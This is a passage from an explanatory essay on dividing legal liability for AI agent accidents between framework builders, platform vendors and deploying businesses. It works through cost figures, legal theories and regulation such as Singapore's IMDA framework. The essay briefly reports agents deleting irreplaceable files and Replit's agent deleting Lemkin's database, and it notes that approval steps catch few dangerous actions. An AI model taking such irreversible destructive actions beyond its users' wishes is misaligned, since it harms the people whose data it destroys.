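If the law had to pick one firm, the business would be the cheapest cost avoider, even though its precaution, narrower permissions, costs twelve times as much as the builder's. But the builder would be the better choice if narrower permissions cut the risk by less than about 64%. That could easily happen with an agent whose whole job is to delete files, since the business can't withhold the right to delete.

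Picking only one firm also misses the best result. The total falls to €525 only if both of them act.

### When two firms can each reduce the risk

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed accidents that more than one party can help prevent. He usually considers an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a pedestrian. The photo company's customers could do little to protect themselves, so the two parties here are the builder and the business.

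If the business alone has to pay, it narrows the permissions, because spending €300 saves it €1,600. The builder gains nothing from the safer default and leaves it out. The total cost is €700 per deployment. That is €175 more than necessary, or an extra €350,000 a year across all 2,000 deployments. A business that knew about the lax default might add an approval step itself. If that cost €150 in an engineer's time, it would be worth doing, but 2,000 businesses would then spend €300,000 on something the builder could have done for €50,000.

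If the builder alone has to pay, it changes the default, but the business has no reason to spend €300 to save the builder money. The total is then €1,025.

Sharing the loss can get both firms to take precautions, since each will act if its share of the loss prevented is greater than the cost. If the builder has set the safer default, the business can prevent €800 of expected loss by narrowing permissions. A business that bears 70% of losses therefore cuts its own expected loss by €560 by spending €300. If the business has narrowed permissions, the safer default prevents €200, so a builder that bears 30% cuts its expected loss by €60 by spending €25. Any split works as long as the business bears more than 37.5% and the builder more than 12.5%. A jury's percentages can therefore be rough and still give both firms the right incentive.

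Sharing losses works less well when a precaution is expensive, because a firm pays the whole cost of its precaution and gets only part of the benefit. If narrowing the permissions cost €750, it would still be worth doing to prevent €800 of loss. But the business would do it only if it bore more than 93.75% of losses, and the builder's share would then be too small to give the builder a reason to take its own precaution.

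Shavell showed that rules based on fault can avoid this problem. One such rule would make the builder pay the whole loss if it shipped the lax default, and otherwise leave the loss with the business. Another would make the business pay if its permissions were too wide, and make the builder pay otherwise.

| Who pays | Builder's choice | Business's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | Lax default | Wide permissions | €2,000 |
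| The business | Lax default | Narrow permissions | €700 |
| The builder | Safer default | Wide permissions | €1,025 |
| 70% the business, 30% the builder | Safer default | Narrow permissions | €525 |
| The builder if its default was lax, otherwise the business | Safer default | Narrow permissions | €525 |
| The business if its permissions were too wide, otherwise the builder | Safer default | Narrow permissions | €525 |

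The last two rules differ in who bears the remaining €200 of expected loss. Whoever bears it has a reason to limit how much agents are used, as well as to take care. Under the first of these rules, the business bears it and might decide that some jobs don't need an agent. Both rules require a court to determine which default and which permissions were reasonable, a task Calabresi's approach was meant to spare courts.

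### When prices and contracts repair the gap

Two firms that deal with each other can sometimes agree on a way around a poor rule. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the parties would agree on the cheapest arrangement no matter which of them the law made bear the loss.

On a hosted platform, the vendor and its customers could plausibly agree on the same precautions whichever of them bears the losses. If customers bear the losses, the vendor can charge careful customers up to €200 more for a safer default that costs it €25. If the vendor bears the losses, it can offer a €500 discount to customers who narrow the agent's permissions, which it can check because the agent runs on its servers. Narrowing the permissions costs the customer €300 and saves the vendor €800 in expected losses, so both are better off.

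Neither deal is likely when businesses download the framework for free, because the builder has no price to raise or reduce and doesn't know who its users are. The safer default would save 2,000 careful businesses €200 each, or €400,000 in total, but no single business will pay €50,000 to save €200, and each can wait for another to pay.

A contract can also create the problem by removing an incentive that the law had supplied. Suppose a vendor caps its liability at a year's fees, €5,000. With narrow permissions, its expected payment is then €20 per customer. The safer default would halve that payment, but it costs €25 and saves the vendor only €10, so the vendor leaves it out.

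Gabison and Xian think builders and users should divide the risk by contract, since builders can't anticipate every use. But they think this should happen only after legislators and courts have made clear who is liable when there is no contract. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more sceptical, noting that experiments do not adequately confirm Coase's theorem and that bargaining works poorly when one side knows more than the other. With AI, even the better-informed side may be unable to describe the risk.

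Even where the firms negotiate, prices may not lead them to spend the right amount on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents and bargain with the supplier over its fee. Competition leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the value its safety work creates. The results are similar in an extension where the supplier is liable. The paper considers everyday errors and a language model developer, not a framework builder, but the builder of a free framework has even less reason to spend because it collects no fees.

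### The case for the business

The strongest argument for placing responsibility mainly on the business is that it knows what the agent is for. The photo company knew the pictures were irreplaceable, chose the mission and granted the deletion rights. It would also have kept the money saved on storage. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) compares holding businesses responsible because they keep the savings to making polluters pay. He argues that a bank that saves money through automated credit scoring should spend some of the saving on staff training, monitoring and other safeguards. If all the duties fell on providers, users might run AI recklessly on the grounds that someone else had certified it.

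Gabison and Xian also compare agents to employees. American law can hold an employer liable for hiring someone without reasonable checks or failing to supervise them. Even a careful employer can be liable for harm an employee causes within the scope of the job. By analogy, a business could be negligent in choosing an agent unsuited to the task, or in delegating a task it should have kept for people. Gabison and Xian think the claim becomes one of negligent supervision once the agent starts choosing other agents for parts of the work.

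This would put some pressure on builders too, since a business that is liable for a careless choice has a reason to prefer frameworks with safer defaults. But vendors publish little about safety, so businesses have little basis for comparing frameworks. This lack of information also weakens the comparison with hiring, because an employer can call an applicant's last manager, while the photo company had no similar way to learn what the framework's approval setting left out.

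Increasing the user's liability doesn't always lead to more careful use either. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor and the firm that designs the doctor's AI tool. In the model, the doctor is liable when relying on a tool that works worse for disadvantaged patients leads to the wrong treatment. Depending on how strongly the firm adjusts its design in response to that liability, the doctor may overuse the tool when liability is low, underuse it at intermediate levels and overuse it again when liability is high. Liability meant to protect disadvantaged patients can even reduce their access to AI. The model is about medicine, but a business's liability could affect a framework's design in similarly uneven ways.

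Inside the business, responsibility may also fall on an employee who had little power to prevent the accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact to protect the driver. An operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the firms behind it. Blaming the employee who clicked "approve" does little for safety if nobody could have read all the requests.

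The safer default in the example halves the risk, but an approval step that interrupts people constantly would reduce it much less. If employees caught only 5% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the default would save a careful business €20 a year and cost €25.

### The case for the builder

One change by the builder reaches every business that uses the framework. In his Lawfare article, Herbosch calls the developer of an AI system the "least cost avoider" because it chooses the design and safeguards and can spread the cost of safety through its prices. AI's complexity also makes it hard for anyone else to find or fix a defect. Gabison and Xian observe that users may be unable to change how an agent works even if they notice a danger. They connect this with the argument, common among legal scholars, that AI providers should be strictly liable.

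Herbosch thinks strict liability for the developer is probably the best rule for very complex uses, such as self-driving cars. Customers can put market pressure on developers only if they understand what they are buying, and they understand less as the setting becomes more complex.

The argument fits some builders much better than others. For simplicity, Herbosch treats everyone upstream of the user as a single "developer", and says the same principles would divide liability among them. But the model developer makes several of the choices he relies on, such as training data and model design. A framework builder controls the safeguards around the model, and one who gives the framework away can't spread costs through prices. The argument fits Replit well, which supplied the whole system that deleted Lemkin's database, but it doesn't fit three volunteers who publish a library.

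Builders can also object that they would be insuring strangers against unknown risks, a point that Gabison and Xian accept. A cautious builder might remove useful tools or stop publishing its framework.

Herbosch also argues that AI can have benefits that neither firm can charge for. Better medical software may help future patients, and a developer can learn from an accident how to make later versions safer. If developers and users pay for all the harm from AI but receive only part of the benefit, they may build and use too little of it. But reducing their liability would leave injured people with the loss, so he suggests that society pay part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. Such support is easier to defend for medical research than for an agent that reduces a company's storage costs.

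The most serious problem is that a business that never pays has little reason to be careful. In the example, such a business leaves its permissions broad, and the total stays at €1,025. Herbosch therefore would not let careless users recover their own losses from the developer.

### Dividing responsibility setting by setting

Herbosch concludes that people who never chose to deal with an agent should be able to claim against both the developer and the business that used it. He would not make the business strictly liable, but its duty of care would grow with its understanding, so its liability would be nearly strict in simple cases where it had all the relevant information.

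This gives the builder a reason to explain its settings clearly, because the business becomes more responsible for each risk it understands. It might also tempt builders to publish hundreds of pages of warnings. To prevent that, courts could count only information the business actually knew, as New York's highest court does for optional safety equipment, or at least only information it could reasonably have found and used.

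Teichmann offers four principles for dividing duties: who controls a feature, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the skills and resources to act. He applies them to model developers, firms that retrain models, firms that build models into products, and deployers. He doesn't treat framework builders as a separate group, but the principles extend to them easily. The table shows how the principles apply to four of the photo company's settings.

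| Setting | Control | Foresight | Benefit | Capability | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deletion | The builder writes it and sets the default; the business can change it | The builder knows that deletion is hard to undo | Both | The builder can fix it once for everyone | The builder, unless the business knowingly switches it off |
| Step cap | The builder sets the default; the business can change it | The business knows how long the job should take | Mostly the business | Either | The business for the number; the builder for explaining what counts as a step |
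| Permissions | The business | The business knows what the files are worth | The business | The business, if the tools allow narrow permissions | The business |
| Mission | The business | The business | The business | The business | The business |

The principles sometimes conflict. Teichmann argues that developers who release a model openly should have fewer duties because they give up control over its use. The builder of an open framework also loses control over its use, but still decides what the next release does by default. Teichmann also hopes that nobody will be able to evade responsibility by blaming others. He relies partly on the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive to provide compensation when a duty is breached.

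Colorado has adopted a version of this position. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the state's new law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developers and deployers by their relative fault in claims under its discrimination law. A lawmaker who wanted both precautions in the example could do something similar for lost data, since the percentages need only be roughly right.

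### Many hands

Dividing responsibility too neatly can leave some of it with nobody. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many people contribute to a result, there may be no one who did enough, or knew enough, to be responsible for the whole. The photo company's loss came from a combination of a default, a permission and a mission. If each setting were judged separately, all three might be acceptable, because plenty of agents run safely with just one of the three.

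Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a business with a duty to oversee an agent also needs the technical means to monitor and override it, which another firm may control. They consider tool makers the hardest case. A tool may determine how much damage an agent can do, but its maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to bind tool makers.

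One response is to hold a single firm liable for the whole result. According to a review of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's work, published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new research, the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability or enterprise liability, which holds a business responsible for its operation as a whole. Letting victims claim full damages from either firm has a similar effect, because the firms, rather than the victims, then bear the losses from any gap between the firms' duties.

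But a firm can only take precautions against what it can see. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of how far a firm can see. The photo company can see the framework, the model and the tools it connected, but probably not the outside services those tools call. The builder can't see the archive, the mission or even the company's name.

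Making a firm liable for risks it can't identify can still compensate victims, but it changes the firm's behaviour only by encouraging general precautions. The builder can't set permissions for a business it has never heard of, but it can ship a safer default and document it. Similarly, a business that can't inspect every distant service can restrict its agent to a short list of them. A sensible division of responsibility would therefore ask each firm to take precautions that don't depend on information it can't get.

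Responsibility is harder to divide when agents choose other agents. In a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan describes a main agent that splits up a request and passes the parts to specialist agents from other companies. No person chose that combination, and the business may not know which agents took part. The American rules on component makers assume that someone selected the parts in advance. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

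Srinivasan proposes that the law require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what it was told and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a log is useless if nobody can connect the agent with a company. She suggests three possible rules for who bears the loss: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the main agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

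The presumption would at least give victims a clear defendant. It would also give the main agent's developer a reason to limit which other agents it can call. But "developer" would need a definition. If the photo company assembled the main agent on a free framework, the presumption would probably fall on the company, even for the behaviour of specialists that the framework selected by default.

### Singapore's official version

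In its governance framework for agentic AI, Singapore's IMDA asks organisations that deploy agents to allocate responsibilities both inside and outside the organisation. The minister Josephine Teo announced the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry.

Inside the organisation, senior managers decide what agents may be used for and how to govern them. Product teams design the agent's limits, test it and monitor it. Security teams set basic protections and check that they work, and employees who use the agent follow the rules and report problems. Contracts should state what model developers, tool makers and other outside suppliers must provide, including on security and data protection.

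IMDA also wants a person to approve irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. At the photo company, the product team would have had to find out whether the framework required approval before deleting, and a named colleague would have been responsible for checking the mission the manager wrote. This helps with the moral crumple zone because it assigns tasks to the people who make the decisions as well as to the person who clicks to approve an action.

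IMDA's scheme divides work among teams within the business by control and knowledge, but relies mainly on the business's contracts to assign tasks to suppliers. This leaves the business responsible for nearly everything its suppliers haven't agreed to do. A large bank can negotiate such contracts, but the photo company downloaded a free framework under a standard licence and has nobody to negotiate with, so the builder's default stays unchanged.

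The framework is guidance, not law, and it doesn't determine who pays for a loss. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a revision on 20 May added case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and people's tendency to over-rely on automation. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament on 4 November that the government was developing further safeguards and standards with industry and foreign partners. Two days later, Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned users of personal agents that they may be liable for what those agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

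An industry scheme from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) gives providers of agent platforms and frameworks a separate role from model providers, application developers and users. This is useful because the AI Act has no such role. But like Singapore's guidance, the scheme cannot make builders accept the responsibility it assigns them.

### Builders that cannot pay

Liability encourages care only if the liable firm has enough to lose. Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem. Suppose the builder in the example has €20,000. Even if every business narrows its permissions, the 2,000 deployments will cause about eight accidents a year, with losses of €800,000. The builder can lose no more than its €20,000, so it has no financial reason to spend €50,000 on a safer default. If its members are volunteers, the threat of a lawsuit is more likely to make them abandon the project than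 improve it.

The business may also be too poor to pay for the harm. A start-up with €10,000 faces an expected loss of only €200 a year, because any accident costing more than €10,000 would bankrupt it. Narrowing the agent's permissions would cost it €300 and save it €160. In that case, a well-funded platform vendor may be the only firm in the chain that liability can influence. A vendor that has to pay for its customers' accidents has a reason to check the permissions they set or require them to carry insurance.

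When the builder is poor and the business is not, it is better to let victims claim from the business. The business can respond by choosing a safer framework, adding its own approval step or contributing to the project. If each of the 2,000 businesses paid €25 a year to a foundation that maintains the framework, this would fully fund the safer default. Some would refuse and benefit anyway, but a few large users might gain enough to pay for it themselves.

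Regulators can also require a safer default. This works even when a firm has no money to lose in a lawsuit, as long as it keeps publishing its framework. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by exempting small developers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, recent laws in California and New York place their duties on large AI developers, but may miss the risks from capable agents that smaller firms build or use. An exemption for small developers would also cover many of the builders that liability can't influence.

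### One firm in both roles

When the same company builds the framework and configures the agent, the incentive problem mostly disappears. The company pays for both precautions and bears the whole loss, so it has reason to take each precaution that is worth its cost. It also knows what the default does and what the files are worth.

A business that writes its own framework may lose economies of scale. If the photo company did so, it could spread the cost of a better default over only one deployment instead of 2,000, so it would not spend €50,000 to save €200. If its engineers could add a simpler approval step for €150, the total would be €650, which is less than the €700 without the step but more than the €525 possible with a shared framework.

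A company can also have both roles in law without filling both in practice. The photo company is both provider and deployer under the AI Act, but it lacks the builder's knowledge and 2,000 deployments.

Large firms can have the same problem internally. If one department maintains the framework and another pays for accidents, the first has no more reason to improve the default settings than an outside builder would. The company can correct this by charging the cost of accidents to the department whose settings contributed to them, or by making one manager responsible for the whole agent.
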